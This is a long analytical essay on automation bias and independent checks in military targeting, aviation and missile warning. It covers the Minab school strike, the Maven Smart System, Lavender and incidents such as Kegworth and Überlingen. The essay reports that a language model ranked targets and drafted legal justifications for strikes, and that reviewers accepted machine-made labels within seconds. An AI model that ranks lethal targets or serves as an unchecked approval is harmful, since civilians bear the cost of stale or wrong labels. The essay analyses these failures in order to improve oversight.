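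When a ship's IFF fails, an aircraft's silence is almost no evidence that it is hostile. In the earlier example, silence raised the odds that an aircraft was hostile 50-fold because friendly aircraft nearly always replied. If the ship cannot receive or display replies, friendly and hostile aircraft both appear silent, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The operators treated this missing data as evidence. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators, who blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

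Other sources of information were also limited at the time. TWZ reports that the Gettysburg's crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and that a radar plane was having trouble with its equipment. Some observers aboard the ship also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the blog Station HYPO, says the ship has another safeguard: it automatically sends an IFF query before every missile launch and cannot fire at an aircraft that gives a valid encrypted reply. If so, the last check before the launch relied on the same system that had already failed to identify the jets. Such a check gives no protection when the receiver is broken, because it permits firing whenever no reply arrives.

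People could still have prevented the second shot. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed before the watch officer gave the order to cease fire, according to Air Force Times. The crew targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Investigators held the captain responsible. They found his decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also accepted that earlier failures, some beyond his control, had limited what he knew. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (crew members' willingness to challenge a mistake). It does not mention the IFF fault.

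The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Navy officials told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. Better software should make IFF more reliable, but crews will still need to know when it is not working, and the new shift on the Gettysburg did not get that information.

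### The losses of 2026

Friendly fire also brought down three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. *Iranian missile or friendly fire?*, by Stephen N R, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses and reports that all six crew members survived. Early accounts differed on what had shot the jets down.

On December 4, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Some US officials at first suspected an Iranian missile, and an Iranian news agency claimed that Iran had shot the jet down, then withdrew the claim. Two days later, US Central Command gave a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", as Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. The full investigation is continuing, and it is not yet clear whether anything hit the jet.

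No inquiry has attributed either incident to automation. "Incorrect targeting" could mean a wrong automated label, a pilot's misidentification, or a weapon that locked on to the wrong aircraft. Targets on the ground are chosen through a different process, but the same caution about blaming automation applies to attacks on them, such as the strike on a school in Minab.

Early official accounts can be badly wrong. In the government's first explanation of the Vincennes shooting, Admiral Crowe repeated the crew's mistaken belief that the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty's inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

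### The shots that nobody investigates

Armed forces hold inquiries when they kill the wrong people. They rarely investigate a crew that fired without confirmation and hit a real enemy, or one that doubted a label and correctly held fire. It is therefore hard to learn from the inquiries how often crews skip checks or how many deaths the checks prevent.

Inquiries usually report how often crews skipped an available check before mistaken shootings, but not how often they skipped it before correct ones. Suppose crews skipped the check in 9 out of 10 mistaken shootings. If they also skipped it in 9 out of 10 correct ones, the first figure does not show that skipping it makes mistakes more likely. If they skipped it in only 1 out of 10 correct ones, the association is strong, though a lack of time may explain both the skipped checks and the mistakes.

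Investigators also know that the aircraft was an airliner, so its climb and its Mode III reply stand out to them from dozens of other reports. The Vincennes's crew had to pick out those two details during a gun battle, when they also had accurate reports that Iran had moved F-14s to the airfield the airliner had left.

The inquiries record a few cases of restraint. US ships made 150 radio challenges in the month before the Vincennes shooting, and USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 the day before it. Accounts of false missile warnings describe some other decisions not to act. But a list of challenges does not show which aircraft a crew nearly fired on or what changed their minds. Navies could learn some of this by studying recordings from uneventful days as closely as Fogarty's team studied the Vincennes's tapes.

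## What went wrong when AI helped to select targets?

Planners who choose buildings to attack often have years to check a target, while a ship's crew may have only a minute to identify an aircraft. Yet on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. No public evidence shows that an AI model gave it that label. But the site passed through AI-enabled software before it reached the first day's target list, and some staff expected the software to catch out-of-date information.

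### How the school stayed on the list

The school building was once inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 there was a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school also had its own website, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

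A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), a 1980s system that is still the Pentagon's official source for target lists. Officials reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database, according to an earlier Bloomberg report (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

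In one early account, a source told the Washington Post that the US had instead identified the building as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts could not refresh every record in time. They updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, citing CNN). That order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, but the people inside a fixed building can change.

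Some records carried warnings that the information was years old and needed review. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* repeats an account from CNN's sources that senior commanders approved the targets anyway for "expediency". Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek version of the CNN report, adds that a senior officer had to approve each flagged site before it could go on the strike list. That approval provided no new evidence about the building.

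The number of targets with such warnings is unknown. If 600 of 1,000 had them and a full review took two hours each, the reviews would have taken 1,200 hours, or 150 eight-hour shifts, which commanders could hardly find in a few days. A ten-minute internet search for each of the 1,000 targets would have taken about 21 shifts. Such a search might well have turned up a school with its own website, though it would not have confirmed that a site was free of civilians.

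Two other checks might have helped. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, had a team that assessed the danger to civilians, but Hegseth's cuts had reduced it from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Commanders can also order "target vetting", in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. It is unclear whether Centcom ordered this, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

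Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* says there were at least three. US forces were attacking the neighboring IRGC base at the time.

Death tolls also differ. Bloomberg's September investigation reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, and Tehran Times attributes the same figures to the Minab prosecutor. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, a total of 182, while The Philadelphia Inquirer cites state media for a total of at least 175. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead in total. Some outlets may have confused the number of children with the total, since 168 appears as both.

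### An investigation nobody outside can read

Most of these details come from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. An Air Force general from outside Centcom submitted the findings in April. By early July, the military had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, according to Cohen's sources. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

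In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the Minab school report would not be published until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was still unpublished nine months into the war, according to Lebanon24's *تقرير أميركي*, which summarizes an article in The Atlantic. President Trump has said he doubts anyone will ever be able to say what happened.

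UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians, according to the Hindustan Times. They also said that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

### What Maven did, as far as anyone has reported

The software was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and other data on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models mark possible targets in images for people to review, and how the system then suggests aircraft or missiles for a strike. Users search and analyze information with the help of large language models, which at that time were Anthropic's Claude. Military Times reports that Claude also ranks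 targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

Maven can correctly identify objects in images about 60% of the time, according to Military Times, but that figure has little bearing on Minab because the school was already labeled as military in a database.

Officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Their account leaves open whether a model or people using the software ranked the site. The officials also said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

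The clearest sign of automation bias is that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. If Maven had no such function, an outdated record wouldn't have triggered an alert either, so the lack of an alert was no evidence that the label was right. The staff may have been relying on alerts that did not exist, whereas the aid in Skitka's experiment alerted the students to 94% of events.

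CNN describes almost the opposite mistake, in which commanders overrode a system's warning that the records were old. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the target-development database and the people who trusted Maven worked at a later stage. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout the review. That would be strange if every reviewer had seen a warning, but not if the warnings were no longer shown once a senior officer had approved the site. The unpublished report may settle which of these happened, and the remedies differ. If staff assume that no warning means no problem, they need to know what the software checks. Commanders who override warnings need enough time to act on them, or a rule that takes an unchecked site off the list.

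### Blaming the software, the analysts or the commanders

Defense One (2026) argues that Maven allowed the military to select targets faster than people could verify them. The scale of the attack supports this, since CSIS estimates that 1,000 strikes in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven, and nothing suggests that the capacity to check targets grew as much. But speed cannot explain why officials never corrected the building's record, even though they reviewed it several times after 2019, when there was no rush.

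*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former military officials and other sources who blamed the people who collect intelligence and maintain target lists. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to put them in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. That depends on what information it receives. A model that searched the internet might have found the school, but one that read only the MIDB would have found the site listed as a naval facility.

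An older case supports Albergotti's sources. In May 1999, long before Maven, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that officials had checked the target against databases that did not show the embassy's new location. Outdated records can therefore cause such a strike without AI. Still, Albergotti's article concluded too soon that the early suspicion of AI was wrong. It appeared in March, six months before officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike at Minab.

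In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) blames the way the Pentagon makes decisions, arguing that the military already knew how to reduce such errors but had dismantled the staff and policies meant to do it. Crootof doesn't think a human in the loop is a solution, because people defer to machines. The example given is weak because the Navy's own inquiry contradicts the claim that the Vincennes's Aegis system mislabeled the airliner as a fighter, but the main argument doesn't depend on it. Human Rights Watch (2026) also describes earlier US safeguards, including using several intelligence sources and confirming a target's military status before approval, and suggests that they broke down.

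Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in that data, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Nothing published contradicts this. But software that works as designed can still contribute to an error if its users think it checks something that it doesn't. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that staff often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract terms.

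These explanations are mostly compatible. Human intelligence work produced the wrong label, commanders decided to go ahead without a fresh review, and Maven made it possible to process so many targets so quickly. The main disagreement is over whether the school would have been hit without the software. With fewer targets, planners might have left the site out or looked at it more closely, but they might have attacked it anyway, since every earlier review had left the label unchanged.

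### Many reviewers, one record

Many people are supposed to review a target like this one. Bloomberg lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New York Times (2026) reported that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data, and that Centcom's officers are supposed to check what they receive from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the MIDB.

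Most of these people ask different questions, but their answers can depend on the same label. A lawyer may ask whether an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target, and a commander may ask whether destroying it would help the campaign. Both can answer correctly and still approve an attack on a school, because neither question is about what the building is now. Their agreement adds no evidence about the building's current use, for the same reason that a second check with a shared cause added little in the earlier arithmetic.

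Even a separate list of protected sites may not help. The MIDB supplies both the no-strike lists and the target lists, according to Pentagon doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed. If the building is recorded there as a "naval facility", it will be missing from the list that should protect it. The Belgrade embassy had the same problem.

An imagery specialist can provide independent confirmation, because a new photograph does not depend on the old label. According to the Los Angeles Times, The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. Images of that age should still have shown the wall and probably the playground, if they were as sharp as the commercial ones. But Albergotti's sources point out that a reviewer who doesn't compare new images with older ones has little reason to doubt the label. Someone who expects a base can mistake a walled yard for a parade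 ground. It would be better for the specialist to describe the building before learning how the database classifies it.

The planners could also have left an unverified building off the first day's list and struck it later, an option that a ship's crew under attack does not have. The Pentagon wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond, but that was a stronger reason to hurry with missile launchers and command posts than with a building that nobody had checked recently.

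### Can Maven check its own targets?

After the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reexamine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new tools had already caught some anomalies.

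Whether this is independent confirmation depends on what data the new tools use. If they mainly compare entries within military databases, they can find contradictions, such as a record that lists a building as a barracks in one field and a clinic in another, but they can't detect an outdated label that every entry repeats. This is Mosier's distinction between coherence and correspondence. At Minab, a comparison that included the 2019 analyst's note could have exposed the conflict, but only if someone had connected the tool that stored the note.

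Public maps, business listings and recent commercial images are a better source because the military did not create them, but they can be incomplete or wrong. A village school may have no website, and an enemy could list a command post as a clinic. A school that appears online is still a strong reason to stop and look, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no civilians are there.

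The new checks could also make automation bias worse. Some staff trusted Maven to flag stale intelligence before anyone is known to have built that function, and they will have more reason to trust it now. How much they should trust it depends on how many bad targets it misses, which can't be estimated from the phrase "some anomalies". The military could measure this by giving Maven old records of sites that have since become schools or hospitals and counting how many it flags.

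Maven still cannot correct the official database, the MIDB. If Maven flags a building and a planner removes it from one strike list, the wrong label stays in the database until someone changes it. Another planner could then pick the same building, much as later reviewers did after the analyst's note.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

In Gaza, by contrast, a machine reportedly produced the label itself. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He based his account on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system scored people by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. They said the army gave broad approval to use its lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of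 them correct.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

Checking the person's sex could rule out a target if a woman had been marked in error or a man's phone had passed to his wife, but it could not catch a male police officer or aid worker whose contacts resembled a militant's. Examining the raw intelligence behind the machine's choice might have revealed that kind of mistake, but the officers said that nobody required them to do so.

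The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definitions. The two accounts conflict on what the system produced and what the reviewers did. The army could have had a written requirement for independent examination while officers under pressure spent 20 seconds per name, but outsiders cannot tell how common that was without the army's records.

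If the reports are right, Lavender and Minab failed in different ways. In Gaza, people had little time to question a new label made by a machine. At Minab, people had made the label years earlier, and there had been time for several reviews before the final rush. In both cases, the person who approved the target could do so without looking at any evidence independent of the label.

### What US rules require

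The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and trained operators. Most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

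The directive covers weapon systems and has no separate rules for planning software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that, much like Maven, identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank them, as long as a person selects what to attack. Planning software connected to missiles arguably falls under that definition, but even then it would normally be exempt from the senior review because a person makes the selection.

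Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets on its own and that commanders decide what to strike. That satisfies the directive's main concern, but people also selected the school as a target. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation or require a second source for the label.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military. Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that commands should consider criteria for positively identifying a target, but it still describes target vetting, which is meant to test the intelligence behind a label, as optional. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Making vetting mandatory for any building whose record is several years old would enforce that standard,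 but only if reviewers had to consult something newer than the record.

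## Has required confirmation worked in cockpits and missile warning?

Airlines and missile-warning centers require the kind of check that Pentagon targeting doctrine leaves optional. Two pilots must agree on which engine has failed before they shut it down, and two different types of sensor should detect a missile attack before commanders treat it as real. Checks against other sources have exposed several false missile warnings, but flight crews have shut down working engines after skipping the cockpit check or ignoring its result.

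### How two pilots shut down an engine

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, so an engine failure is rarely fatal unless the crew shuts down the wrong one. *TransAsia Airways Flight GE235* (Aviation Safety Council, 2016) reproduces a typical drill to prevent this, taken from the manuals of TransAsia, a Taiwanese airline. One pilot flies the aircraft while the other, the pilot monitoring, calls out the warning on the engine display. Once the pilot flying acknowledges it, the pilot monitoring opens the display page for the affected system, looks for a matching warning light, and names the fault.

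If a propeller engine loses power on takeoff, the crew also checks that the good engine has automatically increased its power and that the failed engine's propeller has automatically feathered, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. The pilot flying handles the power levers, while the pilot monitoring handles the levers that feather a propeller and cut off fuel to the engine. Both pilots must respond aloud before either reduces power on the failed engine, cuts off its fuel or pulls its fire handle.

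The drill protects against more mistakes if the pilots use different evidence. In *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck*, Berman, Kochan and colleagues (2017) distinguish alerts, which manufacturers design to attract attention, from cues, which nothing highlights, such as a smell of smoke or an abnormal gauge reading. To catch a false alert, the pilots need to check for cues such as a drop in torque or a sudden pull to one side.

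### Kegworth: a check that seemed to succeed

On January 8, 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 was climbing on its way to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The pilots felt heavy vibration and smelled burning, but had no fire warning or other alert. According to *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer replied, "It's the le... it's the right one." Nineteen seconds after the vibration began, the captain told him to throttle it back, and the first officer closed the throttle of the right engine, which was working normally.

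Boeing's training told pilots to evaluate all the cockpit indications and positively identify a problem before acting. The captain said afterwards that he had looked at the engine instruments but found no clear answer. He had suspected the right engine because he thought the smoke was coming from the cabin, which got most of its air from that engine. On this model, some of the cabin air came from the left engine too. Trimble thought it more likely that the captain had accepted the first officer's answer. If so, the captain's agreement was not an independent check.

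Trimble noted that if the instruments gave no answer, the captain could reasonably have tested each engine in turn by reducing its power to see whether the vibration stopped. But the shuddering stopped as soon as the right throttle closed, which convinced both pilots that they had found the fault. It had probably stopped because they had just disconnected the autothrottle, which allowed the damaged left engine to settle. The test gave the result they expected even though the right engine was sound. It also removed some of the evidence, because they could no longer compare the two engines' readings at normal power.

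They still had time for another check, because they did not cut the right engine's fuel until about two minutes after the vibration began. The left engine's vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for about three minutes, but neither pilot noticed its small pointer. Many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen fire or sparks coming from the left engine, but nobody corrected the captain when he announced that there had been trouble with the right engine. Passengers may have assumed that the pilots knew better, and the attendants said they had not heard him mention the right engine.

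About seven minutes after the shutdown, the captain began to review what had happened. A radio call from air traffic control interrupted him, and he did not resume. The left engine lost power on the final approach, and the aircraft crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

This was not automation bias, because no machine had given the crew a wrong label. Trimble argued that the pilots would probably not have made the mistake if the vibration gauges had included a visual warning. A more prominent alert might have helped them more than a rule requiring them to agree.

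### TransAsia 235: confirming one engine and shutting down the other

On February 4, 2015, the right propeller of a TransAsia ATR 72 feathered 37 seconds after takeoff, probably because of a faulty electrical connection. The engine display correctly showed the procedure for a failure of engine two, the right engine. Five seconds later, the captain flying the aircraft said he would pull back the throttle of engine one. The other captain replied, "wait a second cross check", but the captain flying had already begun to move the throttle.

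The captain monitoring then carried out the check, confirming the two automatic responses and announcing, "okay now number two engine flameout confirmed." The captain flying answered "okay" but left engine one's power reduced. The crew cut off that engine's fuel 46 seconds after the first warning, and about 40 seconds passed before they realized they had lost both engines. By then they were too low to restart one in time. Shortly before the crash, the captain flying said he had pulled back the wrong throttle. The accident killed 43 of the 58 people on board.

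The check was based on the right information and gave the right answer, but it did not stop the captain from moving the wrong lever. Many airlines have the pilot hold the lever without moving it while the other pilot confirms that it is the correct one, so that the crew checks the action as well as the diagnosis.

Aviation Safety Council investigators found signs that the drill had been weak before the accident. An instructor had noted that the captain flying tended to rush through procedures without coordinating with the other pilot. The investigators also interviewed 12 of the airline's ATR pilots and heard that some senior captains preferred gestures to the standard spoken calls. Some first officers would challenge a captain who broke procedure but would not insist on a correction.

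### Rarer failures, less practice

Most crews handle engine trouble correctly, according to *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998), a study by the US and European aerospace industry associations, AIA and AECMA. The study still counted about three accidents a year worldwide in which a crew on a commercial flight mishandled a manageable engine fault. About two more a year occurred while crews practiced engine failures in real aircraft. These figures include loss of control and other mistakes as well as shutting down the wrong engine.

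The rate of such accidents per flight had stayed roughly constant for years, even though engines had become much more reliable. If engine faults become half as common while the accident rate stays the same, each fault is twice as likely to lead to an accident. AIA/AECMA pointed to crews' lack of experience with real failures and to simulators that often lacked realistic noise and vibration. Trimble had also noted that nearly every engine problem in simulator training ended in a shutdown, so pilots got more practice at shutting engines down than at deciding whether they should. A later industry project, ATA/FAA's *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009), produced training material and a package to make simulated engine faults more realistic.

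The study does not show how many wrong shutdowns the two-pilot drill prevented. It also found no clear evidence that better engine-failure indicators reduced mistakes, so Trimble's view that a visual warning would have helped at Kegworth is plausible but untested.

### How the 737 MAX learned to compare its sensors

Software can compare two readings on every flight, unaffected by fatigue or time pressure, but only if engineers design it to. Boeing created the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s in unusual conditions. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high.

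The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS acted on only one at a time. FAA (2020) lists this as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, even though the other sensor was giving a contrary reading. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

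MCAS now compares the angle-of-attack sensors and ignores their data if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The FAA also required an alert to tell pilots when the sensors disagree, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

Suppose one sensor reads 5 degrees and the other reads 25. The software can detect the disagreement but can't determine which sensor is wrong. It can still respond safely by switching MCAS off, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. If a third sensor reads 6 degrees, the software can reject the reading of 25 and leave MCAS on. Two sensors are therefore enough when stopping is safe, but a system that must keep working needs a third.

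The table assumes that each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being badly wrong on a flight and that the sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of acting on a wrong reading | Chance that a disagreement stops the system |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | None, because there is nothing to compare |
| Two that must agree | At most 1 in 100 million | About 2 in 10,000 |
| Three, with a majority vote | At most about 3 in 100 million | At most about 3 in 100 million |

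If 1 in 100 faults in the first sensor also caused a matching error in the second, the chance of both sensors giving the same wrong reading would rise to about 1 in a million, which is 100 times the chance shown in the table.

European regulators asked for more than the two-sensor comparison, though FlightGlobal reports that they accepted there was no formal requirement for a third physical sensor. Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* describes the resulting system, which adds a third source of angle-of-attack data and uses five software monitors to detect and exclude a faulty sensor. The third source is "synthetic" because software estimates the angle from other measurements, so it is a good check only to the extent that those measurements do not depend on the faulty sensor.

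Boeing tested the system on the largest MAX, the 737-10, which finished its planned certification flights in July 2026, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). Starting one year after the FAA approves the 737-10, the law requires newly built MAX aircraft to have this system or an equivalent, and after three years every MAX in service must have it (Federal Register, 2025).

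### Two frozen sensors that outvoted a good one

A majority vote among sensors fails if most of them share the same fault. On November 27, 2008, an Airbus A320 with three angle-of-attack sensors crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. French investigators found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water a few days earlier without properly protecting the sensors. Water got into two of the three and froze during the flight, leaving both stuck at similar angles.

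The crew then flew very slowly at low altitude to test the automatic protection against a stall, a loss of lift caused by too high an angle of attack. The two frozen sensors gave matching readings, so the computers relied on them instead of the one that still worked, and the protection did not activate. The aircraft stalled, and the crew lost control.

A better check would have relied on measurements that the water could not affect, for example by comparing the measured angle with the aircraft's speed and weight. The pilots could also have tested the protection at a higher altitude, where they would have had more time to recover if it failed.

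### Why pilots obey a collision warning at once

Pilots must follow instructions from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) without asking anyone to confirm them. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates whether they will come too close. If a collision looks likely within roughly half a minute, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

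On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two radar screens, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, while the Boeing's issued a command to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the TCAS commands. Both aircraft descended and collided 43 seconds after his first instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

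German investigators of the Überlingen collision found that the rules on conflicts between the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) and controllers were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller. A similar conflict had nearly caused two Japan Airlines jets to collide 17 months earlier. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into the ground.

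The threshold formula helps explain the exception. A needless climb of a few hundred feet is usually harmless and easy to reverse, unlike a collision. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as a needless climb, pilots should obey an instruction to climb when the chance of a collision is above about 1 in 100,000. Waiting for confirmation could use up the time they need to avoid the collision.

A controller is also a poor source of confirmation in this situation. At Überlingen, the controller had older information than TCAS and did not know what TCAS had told the other crew. If a pilot waits or does the opposite of what TCAS instructs, the other aircraft's coordinated maneuver may make a collision more likely. TCAS can be wrong if a transponder reports the wrong altitude, but the controller's screen normally shows the same reported altitude, so asking the controller would not reveal the error.

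Engineers and regulators do most of the checking of TCAS before flight, by testing the system and studying past encounters, so pilots can follow its instructions in the few seconds when they have no time to check them.

### Two kinds of sensor for missile warning

Missile launches are irreversible, so the case for waiting is much stronger. Under the US military's rule of dual phenomenology, two types of sensor that use different physical effects should agree before commanders treat a missile attack as real. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars detect radio waves reflected off missiles in flight.

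Radar and satellite heat sensors are unlikely to be fooled by the same thing. In 1960, a new US radar in Greenland mistook reflections from the rising moon for missiles, but the moon would not have looked like a rocket launch to a heat sensor. Sunlight can confuse a satellite without producing a radar reflection.

Confirming a warning with a second sensor takes time. A land-based missile needs about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States. Satellites can detect its launch within about a minute, but radars may not detect it until 10 or 15 minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. A missile from a submarine near the coast may arrive so soon that there is little time to compare sensor readings. Waiting is less risky for a country with missile submarines at sea, because it can still retaliate after an attack.

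### November 1979 and June 1980: checking around the computer

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system during a test. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and in about six minutes they established that the alarm was false.

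On June 3, 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD officers reported no sign of an attack, and the warning sites confirmed this. The numbers on the screens changed in ways that made no sense, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

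A faulty computer chip caused the false alarm. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages that looked like attack warnings but listed zero missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and nothing in the system checked whether the numbers had changed on the way. The fault caused another false alarm three days later.

In both years, the error arose in the computers that handled the warnings, after the satellite and radar data had been combined, so having two independent types of sensor gave no protection against it. The officers found that the alarms were false by contacting the sensor sites directly, which bypassed the faulty display.

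Procedure mattered more than any one person's judgment in these cases, because officers at several posts knew whom to call and what to ask. They also took precautions they could reverse, such as starting bomber engines. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate facility and added checks to detect corrupted messages.

### September 1983: Petrov's judgment

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow when its computers reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm, before ground radars could have detected any missiles. The radars later found nothing.

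Investigators traced the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had registered as rocket engines. All the warnings came from the same satellite system under the same conditions, so the fifth launch report added little evidence beyond the first.

Petrov later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the satellite system because it was new. Five missiles were more likely in a false alarm than in a real first strike, so his reasoning was sound but not conclusive. An attack could also have begun with a few missiles aimed at command centers, and Petrov said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

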